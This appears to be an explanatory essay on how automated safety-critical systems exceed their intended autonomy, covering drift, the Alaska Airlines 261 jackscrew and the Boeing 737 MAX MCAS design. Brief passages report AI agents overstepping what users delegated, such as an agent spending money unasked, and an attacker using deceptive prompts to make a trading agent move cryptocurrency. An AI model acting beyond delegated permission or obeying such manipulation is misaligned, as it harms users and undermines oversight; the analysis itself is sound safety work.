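# How safety-critical automated systems come to act more independently than their designers intended

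## What it means for a system to act more independently than intended

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Software now does much of the work in such systems. It trims aircraft in flight, opens and closes valves in chemical plants, steers cars and, in some air-defence batteries, fires missiles. Financial markets and large computer networks rely on similar automation, and a fault there can cause large losses within minutes. Engineers normally decide beforehand what the software may do alone and where a person has to choose or check. In several well-investigated accidents, the software was doing more alone than they had allowed, and often nobody had decided that it should.

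### Authority, autonomy and the four functions

In everyday speech, people treat authority and autonomy as the same property. Authority is what a system can do to the world by itself, and how strongly. Autonomy is the extent to which it decides and acts without a person choosing or checking each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows how much the two can differ in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background, unwatched. It has a great deal of autonomy but almost no authority (the paper's term is "agency"). An agent with many tools has far more authority, but little autonomy if it keeps asking its user for direction.

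A system can also be more autonomous in some functions than in others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of an automated system into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For an imaginary hospital pump that gives a drug to keep up a patient's blood pressure, these would be reading the pressure from a sensor, working out that it is falling, choosing a higher dose, and driving the motor. An engineer could automate the first two and leave the dose to a nurse, or automate all four and give the nurse thirty seconds to veto a change. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same division, a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

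A single number for a system's "level" of autonomy does not show where a decision has moved, which is what matters here. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to stop debating such levels. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes the task force's reasoning that a mission consists of many functions that change as it goes on, and that people and computers can share each one differently.

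Intended autonomy is what the design, the safety analysis or the official approval sets out. Exercised autonomy is what the system has in use. A system acts more independently than intended when its exercised autonomy exceeds its intended autonomy in at least one of the four functions. For example, the pump's safety file may specify that a nurse confirms every dose change. If the pump changes doses on the ward while the nurse is in another room, it exceeds its intended autonomy in the deciding function, even if its software has not changed since it arrived.

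People can also use less autonomy than a machine has. Bradshaw and colleagues note that NASA's engineers managed the early Mars rovers closely from Earth because a failure would have cost so much, and left part of the rovers' ability to act alone unused.

### Five ways autonomy grows

A system can act more independently than its designers intended when it gains more authority, operates in a wider range of conditions, has fewer independent safeguards or weaker supervision, or infers permissions for itself.

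More authority is the least obvious of these, because strictly speaking a more powerful system is not a more autonomous one. A pump that can double a dose makes no more decisions than a pump that can raise it by a tenth. But the more powerful pump leaves people less control over the outcome. A nurse who spots a mistaken rise of a tenth has time to correct it, whereas a doubled dose may have done harm before anyone looks. People also have less control when an action can't be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes human approval, which designers can choose to require, from reversibility, which depends on the action itself.

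A system's operating conditions are the roads, speeds, weather, loads or markets for which its makers designed and tested it. Narrow conditions leave a machine few decisions, because people have made most of them in advance. London's Docklands Light Railway has long run as an autonomous system with a good safety record, and McDermid and colleagues point to its controlled surroundings, where physical barriers restrict access to the tracks and signals govern the traffic. On an open street, the same control program with the same instructions would have to make decisions that the barriers and signals had made unnecessary, and far more would depend on its choices.

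An independent safeguard works whether or not the main software does. One common kind is the interlock, a device or program that blocks an action unless stated safety conditions hold. The pump, for example, might have a mechanical stop that caps the flow whatever the software commands. If the next model leaves out the stop, an unchanged dosing program can deliver a drug to the patient faster than the stop would have allowed.

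Supervision can weaken even when the machine and its surroundings stay the same. People may check an automated system less after seeing it work reliably, which is called automation complacency. In 2003, automated Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Breaking Defense (2017) lists the Patriot among the systems that killed people because operators could not switch quickly enough from watching a computer to directing it.

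Some of the best figures on supervision come from a less dangerous setting, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which by default asks for approval of every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40% of sessions, though the default was the same for both groups. Anthropic offers automatic approval as a setting, so its use is not in itself autonomy beyond what the designers intended. The figures are not clear evidence of complacency either, because experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newcomers did, in about 9% of turns against 5%. They seem to have switched from checking actions beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong, which is reasonable only where mistakes are easy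 to reverse.

Inferred permissions are mostly a problem of AI agents. A program with fixed rules does what the rules cover, but an agent that receives a request in ordinary language has to infer what the request permits. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs in the neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 695 reported incidents and classed 261, including this one, as "boundary violations", where an agent reached further or did more than the user understood they had delegated. The category is broad enough to include a photo editor that lightened a student's skin when she had asked for a more professional headshot, and only 91 of the 261 incidents involved agents that were largely working on their own. Because the counts depend on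 what people reported, they don't show how often boundary violations happen.

Operator was able to use the card, but the user had not asked it to spend money. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do.

### Accidental autonomy, and automation that is wrong, strong and silent

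Safety engineers use the term accidental autonomy for autonomy that arises in a system nobody designed to be autonomous. John McDermid applied the term to the Boeing 737 MAX in the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019). He argued that Boeing may never have thought of one of the aircraft's flight controls as autonomous, although it made decisions without involving the pilots. *The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy* (Faulkner and Nicholson, 2020) describes how this can happen. Engineers make small changes that matter for safety only in combination. Pressure on costs encourages them to reuse existing designs and processes, and the people who assess the result rely on their familiarity with the reused parts, which may now be doing a different job. Everyone assumes that the analysis is complete. At the extreme, a system carries out safety-related functions with no human oversight. Faulkner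 and Nicholson based this account on the 737 MAX accidents, so applying it to other industries requires separate evidence.

Accidental autonomy is only one way a system can exercise more autonomy than its designers intended. A self-driving car can end up on roads its makers never meant it for, but its autonomy is not accidental, because they know the car is autonomous. Accidental autonomy has its own danger because nobody plans for a handover. As McDermid's essay stresses, a person who has to take control from a machine needs knowledge of the machine and time to act. Designers who do not think of the machine as making decisions have little reason to provide either.

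*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes automation with three properties. It is wrong when its actions suit its internal model of the world but the model does not match the world. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of such "literal-minded" machines in 1950. It is strong when it has the authority to carry out the mistaken action. It is silent when people can see little of what it is doing or will do next. If the pump's pressure sensor slips off the patient's arm and reads close to zero, raising the dose is the correct response to that reading. If the pump can raise the dose a long way and its screen shows only a green light, the patient is in serious trouble before the nurse knows that anything has happened. Dekker and Woods also call automation difficult to direct when people cannot easily correct it while it is running.

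A system can be all of these things with exactly the autonomy its designers intended, so the phrase explains how harm happens but not how the system came to be able to cause it. The two are connected during design, because engineers are unlikely to insist on a second sensor or a better display for a system that is left out of the safety case, the formal argument that a design is safe. According to Dekker and Woods, Boeing worked to keep the 737 MAX's new flight control out of the safety case, and its test pilots dismissed a question raised in 2015 about the control's dependence on a single sensor.

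When an automated system acts silently, people may also not know who is in charge. The lecture slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarise Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Crews could be unsure who or what had authority over which function of the aircraft, and one automated system could obscure the misbehaviour of another. Even the person whose job is to supervise a system may therefore be unable to tell how independently it is acting. Woods expects the same problems with AI agents as people delegate more to them.

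### Hard cases

A one-off malfunction, even a dangerous one, falls outside the definition. If the pump's motor jams once and empties the syringe into the patient, no decision has passed from a person to the machine. Bradshaw and colleagues split autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A thermostat that has lost its calibration is less self-sufficient but no more self-directed. A malfunction can still reveal a loss of supervision, for example if the safety analysis relied on a bedside nurse to catch a jammed motor and the ward stopped posting one a year ago.

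Deliberate misuse makes a system more independent than intended only when a person no longer chooses its actions. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who got into the dashboard of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. The attacker chose the transfer, so the agent had not become more autonomous. If a nurse tapes down the pump's confirm button, however, nobody chooses or checks the doses from then on, so the pump acts more independently than intended even though the taping was deliberate. Staff who do this rarely mean harm. They are usually adopting a workaround, a departure from the intended procedure that gets the work done.

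A more capable version with unchanged permissions is a harder case. If new software helps the pump predict blood pressure better but the pump still waits for the nurse, it has more ability but no more autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, compares such a system to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask before starting. Anthropic's data also suggest that autonomy in use does not simply follow ability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of Claude Code's turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across new model releases, whereas sudden jumps at those releases would have suggested that the models themselves caused it.

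A permission can still become outdated. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, observe that an agent may gain a new tool, or move from testing code to releasing it, under a permission the user gave for something less consequential. If only the task changes, the agent's next action can have much larger consequences even though all its components are the same. Whether there is a gap between intended and actual independence depends on what people assumed when they gave the permission. There is no gap if the people who approved the old version would have approved the new one on the same terms, but there is one if they allowed broad access only because the old version could make little use of it, even though the written permission has not changed.

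The easiest case to judge is an expansion of autonomy that everyone openly approved. When the maker, the hospital and the regulator agree after a trial that the pump may change doses without confirmation, intended autonomy rises with exercised autonomy and no gap opens, even if the decision later turns out badly. Much autonomy is deliberately chosen in this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 deployed agents, found six business products in which people set the triggers and limits by hand, then an event such as a new email starts the agent and no human takes part in the task. However, approval covers only what the approver knew about. If the regulator examined a pump that could raise a dose by a tenth, and the hospital received one that can double it, the regulator approved only the smaller increase.

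### Whose intention counts

So far the pump has had one intended level of autonomy, but real systems often have several. The pump's maker may have designed it for intensive care, with a nurse always within reach, and the regulator may have approved it on that basis. A short-staffed hospital may have bought it to run unattended at night. The pump would then be acting as independently as the hospital intended, but much more independently than the maker and regulator intended.

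*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an AI agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from its principal, on whose behalf it acts. What the principal authorises determines what the agent is entitled to do. On this view, ownership does not include the right to widen the agent's role, and an agent can perform every step correctly and still drift outside what the principal authorised.

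Regulated machinery has no exact counterpart to the principal, but the distinction between possession and permission still applies. It is a reason to use the official approval, where one exists, as the main standard for what was intended. Training and staffing also depend on what the approval assumed, and the passengers, patients and passers-by who bear the risk had no say in the design or purchase. But a regulator may have understood the system poorly or trusted the maker's description, in which case the approval records what somebody examined and little about what anybody wanted. That seems a good reason to state the gap separately for each party, but only a weak reason to ignore the approval. Stating it separately also covers cases that the word "accidental" would miss, such as a maker knowingly building in more autonomy than the regulator was told about. The system then exceeds what was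 approved while doing what the maker planned.

Sometimes nobody wrote the intention down. McDermid and colleagues say that newer autonomous systems typically have objectives that people can define only partly or implicitly. Machine learning makes this worse, because developers train the system on examples instead of defining the objective directly. Unwritten intentions can still be inferred from the system's design and training materials. A confirm button implies that somebody expected a person to press it, and an alarm implies that somebody expected a person to hear it. A training course that never mentions a function suggests that no one expected the trainees to supervise it.

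When not even traces of the designers' intent remain, nobody can show that a system exceeded its intended autonomy. The most anyone can claim is that nobody decided how much autonomy it should have, which is close to what Faulkner and Nicholson call accidental autonomy. That is still a safety problem, because nobody can have analysed the hazards of a role that was never described.

Many real cases mix several kinds of growth. The table places each under the kind it shows most plainly.

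| How exercised autonomy grows | What a person no longer settles | Case |
|---|---|---|
| More authority | Whether a mistaken action stays small enough to correct | The Boeing 737 MAX; automated trading, where programs commit money faster than staff can follow |
| Fewer independent safeguards | Whether a dangerous command takes effect | Radiotherapy machines and chemical plants that ran without working safeguards |
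| Wider operating conditions | How to handle situations outside the original design | Driver assistance and test vehicles outside their intended conditions |
| Weaker supervision | Whether each decision is sound | Patriot missile crews; reviewers who approve without checking |
| Permissions the system infers | How far a request extends | AI agents that go beyond what their users asked for |

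## Why small, uneventful steps can add up to a large change

A hospital could come to let its blood-pressure pump run unattended through gradual changes rather than a single decision. Nurses might first confirm dose changes from the doorway, then from the nurses' station, and then in hourly batches. Drift is this slow movement of practice away from the design or the rules, through small steps that each seem acceptable. Because the change is gradual, nobody can say exactly when the pump gained much more autonomy than its maker intended.

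Many safety researchers expect drift wherever people run dangerous equipment under pressure. Their argument has three premises:

1. The wish to save money and effort pushes practice mostly in one direction.
2. People cannot see exactly where practice stops being safe.
3. When a change causes no trouble, people compare the next change with it and not with the original design.

If all three hold, practice keeps moving closer to becoming unsafe, even if nobody is careless or breaks a rule, until an accident or an outside check stops it.

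### Rasmussen's three boundaries

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the best-known form of this argument. It models the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the organisation loses too much money to survive; past the second, staff have more work than they can bear; and past the third, the work is unsafe. Managers push practice away from financial failure, and workers looking for easier methods push it away from overload. Both pressures move practice toward the safety boundary.

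People also vary their methods from day to day for many reasons. Rasmussen compares this to Brownian motion, the random jostling of small particles. Random variation alone doesn't take practice far. If a ward makes 100 equal-sized changes, each equally likely to go toward the boundary or away from it, practice will typically end up about 10 steps from where it began. If each change has a 60% chance of going toward the boundary, practice will end up 20 steps closer on average. After 10,000 changes, the distances are 100 and 2,000 steps, so even a modest bias eventually outweighs the randomness.

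Backup defences make the safety boundary harder to see. Dangerous equipment usually has several defences so that one can fail without causing harm, but this also means people may not notice when one is gone. Suppose nurses no longer check the doses on the pump. The mechanical stop still limits the flow, so no one is harmed. Meanwhile, the maker removes the stop from its next model because it assumes nurses check every dose. Each decision is safe only if the other party keeps its defence in place. Rasmussen found this pattern behind the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium, where the people responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and docking had each tried to cut costs without seeing how their choices combined.

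Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, applied the model to hospitals and added a safety margin, a line that an organisation draws short of where it believes the danger lies. Only an accident shows unambiguously where the real boundary is. When staff cross the margin and nothing bad follows, they tend to move it outward, and a widely publicised accident usually moves it back. In one hospital, staff had made a routine of starting operations before an intensive-care bed was free, expecting one to become available. One day none did, and they had to cancel an operation after anaesthetising the patient.

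Researchers have also turned Rasmussen's model into a system dynamics simulation, a computer model of quantities that feed back on one another over time. The simulated organisation faces pressure to improve its performance, and its boundary of acceptable performance can shift. In a variety of scenarios, it drifts into operating at very high risk of catastrophic failure, much as Rasmussen described. The simulation shows that the pressure and the movable boundary are enough to produce drift, but because both are assumptions, it does not show whether any particular hospital or airline works that way.

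### What an uneventful record can show

Using a new practice 200 times without an accident establishes little about its safety, though staff will naturally feel that it is safe. If each use has the same chance p of an accident, independent of the other uses, the chance of getting through n uses without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 uses without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is therefore about 3/200, or 1.5%.

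A hospital might tolerate no more than one serious accident in 10,000 uses of a practice. A record of 200 uses without an accident is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk 150 times as high. A practice with a one-in-10,000 risk would get through 200 uses without an accident 98% of the time, and one with a one-in-1,000 risk would do so 82% of the time, so staff would probably notice nothing if their practice became ten times as dangerous. To rule out a risk above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, they would need about 30,000 uses without an accident.

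Engineers rarely rely on the accident record alone. Component tests and a hazard analysis may give the pump's maker good reason to believe that the risk is far below 1.5%. But that reasoning applies to the way the analysis assumed the pump would be used. Once the ward has moved away from that practice, the uneventful record may be the only evidence left.

### Ten reasonable steps

Suppose the pump's safety analysis assumes that a nurse checks it every 10 minutes, and that a wrong dose starts to injure the patient after 30. The ward is busy, so after every 20 uneventful uses it lengthens the interval between checks by 12%. The first increase is a little over one minute and the tenth a little over three, so a manager who compares each new interval only with the previous one will find nothing alarming. But the tenth increase takes the interval from just under 28 minutes to 31, and a nurse may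 arrive too late to prevent injury.

By then the ward has 200 uses without an accident, but only 20 of them were at the 28-minute interval and none were at 31. For the 28-minute interval alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 15%. Crossing the boundary may not cause an accident straight away, because a late check does harm only when the pump happens to give a wrong dose, so the ward may well go on to an eleventh step.

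A wider margin may only delay the problem. If patients could tolerate a wrong dose for 60 minutes instead of 30, the ward would use up the extra half-hour in six more steps. Rasmussen argues that people are likely to adapt to safety improvements in general until they have used up the added margin. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary itself visible and let people practise working near it. Comparing each new interval with the original one also works. If the ward had required a new analysis for any interval more than 50% above the original 10 minutes, it would have had to stop at the fourth step.

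### Vaughan, Snook and Dekker

People may drift because they can't see the danger, as in Rasmussen's model, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which they saw warning signs and got used to them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets. NASA had found signs of erosion on these seals in 14 of the previous 24 missions (Sedlar, Irwin and Martin, 2023). According to Vaughan, technical experts at NASA repeatedly redefined such anomalies as normal, until the anomalies no longer counted as a reason to stop. She called this the normalization of deviance, a phrase popularized by a 1996 book on the disaster (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*).

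NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam insulation from the fuel tank struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied Vaughan's concept to both accidents. Foam had come off the tank's left bipod ramp on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Accident statistics were not the main difficulty in either case. The 24 missions without a loss before the first accident could rule out only a loss rate above about 12%, but engineers had also examined the damaged seals, which were much more informative than the count of safe landings.

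Scott Snook developed the idea of practical drift to explain how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Headquarters writes rules for groups that have to coordinate closely, but most of the time the groups work apart, and each adapts the rules to its own job. This causes no trouble until an unusual event makes the groups depend on each other again, and each expects the others to follow the written rules. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* summarises the model in three dimensions: how closely the situation ties groups together, the logic people act on, and time. Unlike Rasmussen's account, Snook's doesn't require any group to be close to a dangerous limit, only that the groups' practices become incompatible. For example, a software team may rely on an alarm that a ward has learned to silence, and neither will find out until the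 alarm is needed.

In Dekker's *Why we need new accident models*, by contrast, the official rules themselves drift. Dekker's example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in January 2000 after a mechanism in its tail failed. A motor turned a long screw, the jackscrew, which moved a nut up and down and so tilted the horizontal tail. Without enough grease, the screw wore away the thread of the nut. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. Dekker traces how the interval grew:

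| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Increase on the previous interval | Multiple of the original 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | At least 100% | 2.3 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% | 5.3 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | 59% | 8.5 |

Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators shaped the maintenance guidance behind these changes, and Dekker stresses that each extension made sense to the people who chose it. Some steps were not very small, however. The last one added 950 hours, about three times the original interval. It also replaced the flight-hour limit with one of eight months, which may have made the size of the increase harder to see.

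Alaska Airlines also inspected the wear less often. The interval between inspections grew from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550, although the manufacturer had recommended 3,600. Nobody was required to keep the measurements, so the airline had no record from which it could have spotted a trend.

*Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, attributes the worn thread to insufficient lubrication. An NTSB letter explains that the longer greasing interval and the regulator's approval of it contributed, because they made a missed or inadequate greasing more likely to cause excessive wear. An aircraft that misses one greasing flies 1,400 hours without fresh grease at a 700-hour interval, and 5,100 hours at a 2,550-hour interval. This drift had left the aircraft much less able to survive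 an ordinary lapse in maintenance. Dekker notes that the recovered jackscrew showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the previous service.

Although no automated system made a bad decision on Flight 261, the time between greasings is comparable to the time between a supervisor's checks on a machine. Both determine how long a fault can grow before anyone can catch it.

These accounts call for different kinds of audit. An auditor who compares what people do with what the rules require could find the kind of drift that Snook describes. The same auditor would have found nothing wrong with Alaska's greasing schedule, because the rules had changed too. Finding that problem requires comparing the schedule with the original engineering reasons for it. Where people have normalised a warning sign, as at NASA, the auditor may need the power to reject their explanation of it.

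### Objections to the drift argument

After a crash, an investigator knows which few of an organisation's thousands of changes mattered, and can easily arrange them into a path toward disaster. Grøtan, in *The Stratified And Dialectical Anatomy Of Organizational Resilience*, accepts that practical drift and the normalization of deviance are powerful metaphors for explaining failures afterwards, but finds them "very difficult to spot in action". Dekker largely agrees that the people involved cannot see their deficiencies as outsiders later do.

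Defenders of the idea can reply that people can measure the direction of change before they know the outcome. Alaska could have plotted its greasing intervals in 1996. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a monitoring program that does something similar for software. Many programs automatically retry failed requests to other programs, which can help the requests succeed but adds to the load. In two of Krasnovsky's test runs, retries made up the same share of attempts, about 17% against a limit of 50%, but the share was falling in one run and rising in the other, which a single reading would not have shown. This answers only part of the objection, because knowing the direction of change doesn't tell an organisation how far it can safely go. Somebody had to choose the 50% limit, and Krasnovsky has not established that it corresponds to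 any real failure.

Critics also object that drift can explain any accident, since every organisation has a budget and has changed its practices at some point. Rasmussen cites the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl to support the model, but this list cannot show how many organisations drifted just as far without coming to harm. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper against the "New View" of safety associated with Dekker, argues that no published, peer-reviewed evidence shows whether any of that school's propositions are valid.

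That is a sweeping verdict, and some research on drift does look beyond single disasters. *On the edge*, for example, uses evidence from the nuclear power industry to connect drift with organisations' resources and how they use them. Still, drift seems too vague to test as a general law. A claim that one organisation drifted can be much more precise. It implies that records will show a series of changes, mostly in the same direction, and that people justified later changes by the success of earlier ones. The organisation can also be compared with others. Soon after the Alaska crash, The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that other carriers greased the part as often as every 500 hours. Cost pressure affects all airlines, so it cannot by itself explain why Alaska went so much longer between greasings than some of them.

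The last objection is that most adaptation makes work safer, because written procedures never anticipate everything and skilled people constantly correct for the gaps. Rasmussen accepts much of this, observing that people practically never follow rules to the letter and that civil servants can stage a strike by following them exactly. Krasnovsky's retries were also useful, since 667 requests succeeded on a third attempt after failing twice.

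The drift argument can hold even if most changes are improvements. Seven changes out of ten might each add a little to the safety margin while the other three remove more than those seven add. The overall effect depends on which changes an organisation keeps. People can usually see at once that a change saves time, whereas a loss of safety may stay hidden for years. But if an organisation measures safety and reverses the changes that reduce it, the average step may well be toward safety. In that case, the first premise is false for that organisation, and there is no reason to expect drift.

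### Evidence that would count against drift

The simplest evidence against drift is a stable record. If nurses checked the pump about every 10 minutes when the hospital bought it and still do, sometimes sooner and sometimes later, drift does not explain an accident. Nor does it explain a large change that somebody made in a single decision. A maker that removes an interlock from a new model may have made a serious mistake, but the removal is a result of drift only if earlier small steps had made the interlock seem unnecessary.

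A long series of changes is not enough either. If the ward had moved from 10-minute to 30-minute checks because a new sensor caught wrong doses within seconds, and had repeated the full safety analysis before each change, the safe limit would have moved along with the practice. Krasnovsky's monitor separates changes in behaviour from changes in the limit. When Krasnovsky tightened the retry limits from 50% to 20%, the software came much closer to a limit even though its behaviour had not changed.

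If people recognised a danger and went ahead anyway, that also counts against drift as an explanation, at least for the final decision. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at a NASA contractor objected to launching because the cold might affect the O-rings, and managers proceeded. Normalization helps explain why years of O-ring erosion had come to seem acceptable, but the managers that night had an explicit warning.

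Drift may occur without causing the accident that follows it. If the nut on Flight 261 would have worn out just as quickly with fresh grease every 300 hours, the longer intervals did not contribute to the crash. Investigators could test this by looking for equally fast wear on aircraft whose owners had kept to the original schedule.

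## Authority added during the design of the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could tilt the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots. During the design, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. On 29 October 2018, MCAS responded to false readings from a sensor by repeatedly pushing down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS did the same on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

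Much of what follows comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote based on an 18-month investigation. Their conclusions about Boeing are harsh, but they quote its internal emails and its replies at length, so readers can often judge the evidence for themselves.

### What MCAS was for

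Boeing decided in 2011 to modify the 737 because it believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete with Airbus. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the new version's larger engines had to go further forward and higher up. Their position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

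A pilot who pulls back the control column to raise the nose should feel steady resistance. In a few extreme manoeuvres, the MAX's column felt lighter than US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules allow. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabilizer. They can also tilt the whole stabilizer to trim the aircraft, so they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. According to the FAA (2020), MCAS tilted the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second to push the nose down when the angle of attack passed a threshold with the flaps up and the autopilot off. This made the column heavier to pull. Pilots could override MCAS with the electric trim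 switches on the control wheel, or turn off the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches.

As Boeing intended, MCAS read the sensor, determined from the angle whether to act, and moved the tail without human involvement. Boeing's KC-46 refuelling tanker for the Air Force already had a version of MCAS with tighter limits. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, had little power to push the nose down, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The MAX version that entered service had none of these restrictions.

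### A new function under an old name

Boeing's first design of MCAS for the MAX was also fairly limited. MCAS would activate only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force (the load that a sharp turn puts on an aircraft) were unusually high. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. A false angle-of-attack reading in gentle flight would not have activated it, because the g-force would have been normal.

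In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. The company's tracking database recorded their concern that "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money through changes to manuals and training. According to an email about the meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS externally as an addition to Speed Trim, an older 737 function that adjusts the stabilizer as the aircraft's speed changes. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf agreed to this.

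Training was a particular worry because Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than "Level B" training to fly the MAX. A lecture or computer course can provide Level B training, while the most demanding level requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft.

Boeing told the House committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its staff had repeatedly identified the system to regulators by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS and that "part of Speed Trim" was technically accurate, but it says Boeing chose that description to avoid scrutiny. The emails support the committee's view of the motive, at least for the people at that meeting, who did not include senior managers.

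Boeing's description of MCAS probably also affected the FAA's review. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing mentioned MCAS at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the larger engines and other differences. The MAX's certification produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features, and none was specifically about MCAS. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later concluded that the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood the function. The panel thought this paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. Faulkner and Nicholson's warning about reused designs applies here, since a familiar name made a new function look like one the FAA already knew.

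### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

By March 2016, test pilots had found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March the programme's leaders approved a redesign that allowed MCAS to operate at those speeds too, with a maximum movement of 2.5 degrees per activation.

The increase had a sound engineering reason. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further to do the same job, and the fourfold increase in movement did not make MCAS four times as powerful in normal use. A mistaken activation was dangerous because the aircraft speeds up as its nose drops, which increases the effect of a stabilizer that is 2.5 degrees out of place. The redesign also removed the earlier g-force condition, so a false angle-of-attack reading could now trigger MCAS during an ordinary climb.

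Unlike the lengthening of Alaska Airlines' greasing intervals, this was one large change that managers approved at a meeting, so "drift" describes it poorly. But the managers did not know everything they were approving. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee that he had signed off on MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

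The MAX has two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors, one on each side near the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. These sensors are exposed and fail fairly often. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". When another engineer asked in June 2016 what would happen if the reading was faulty, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but in both crashes it kept operating. The aircraft's computers can detect a broken circuit, but if a sensor is bent or miscalibrated, they treat its false reading as valid.

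### How few activations it takes

Each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a set amount from wherever it already was. If the stabilizer can tilt another 5 degrees nose-down and nobody corrects the movements, it reaches its limit after nine activations of 0.6 degrees, but after only two of 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, each 2.5-degree movement lasts about nine seconds.

Pilots naturally use the trim switch to bring the nose back up, but on the MAX this also reset MCAS. If the sensor still indicated a high angle of attack five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. A crew could keep the aircraft level as long as it completely reversed each movement. If it reversed only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, every cycle would start half a degree further nose-down than the one before, and the stabilizer would reach its limit on the sixth activation.

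On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. At that pace, a crew that left half a degree of stabilizer movement uncorrected each time would run out of stabilizer travel in less than two minutes. They might lose control even earlier. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that two activations without any correction made the control column too heavy to move.

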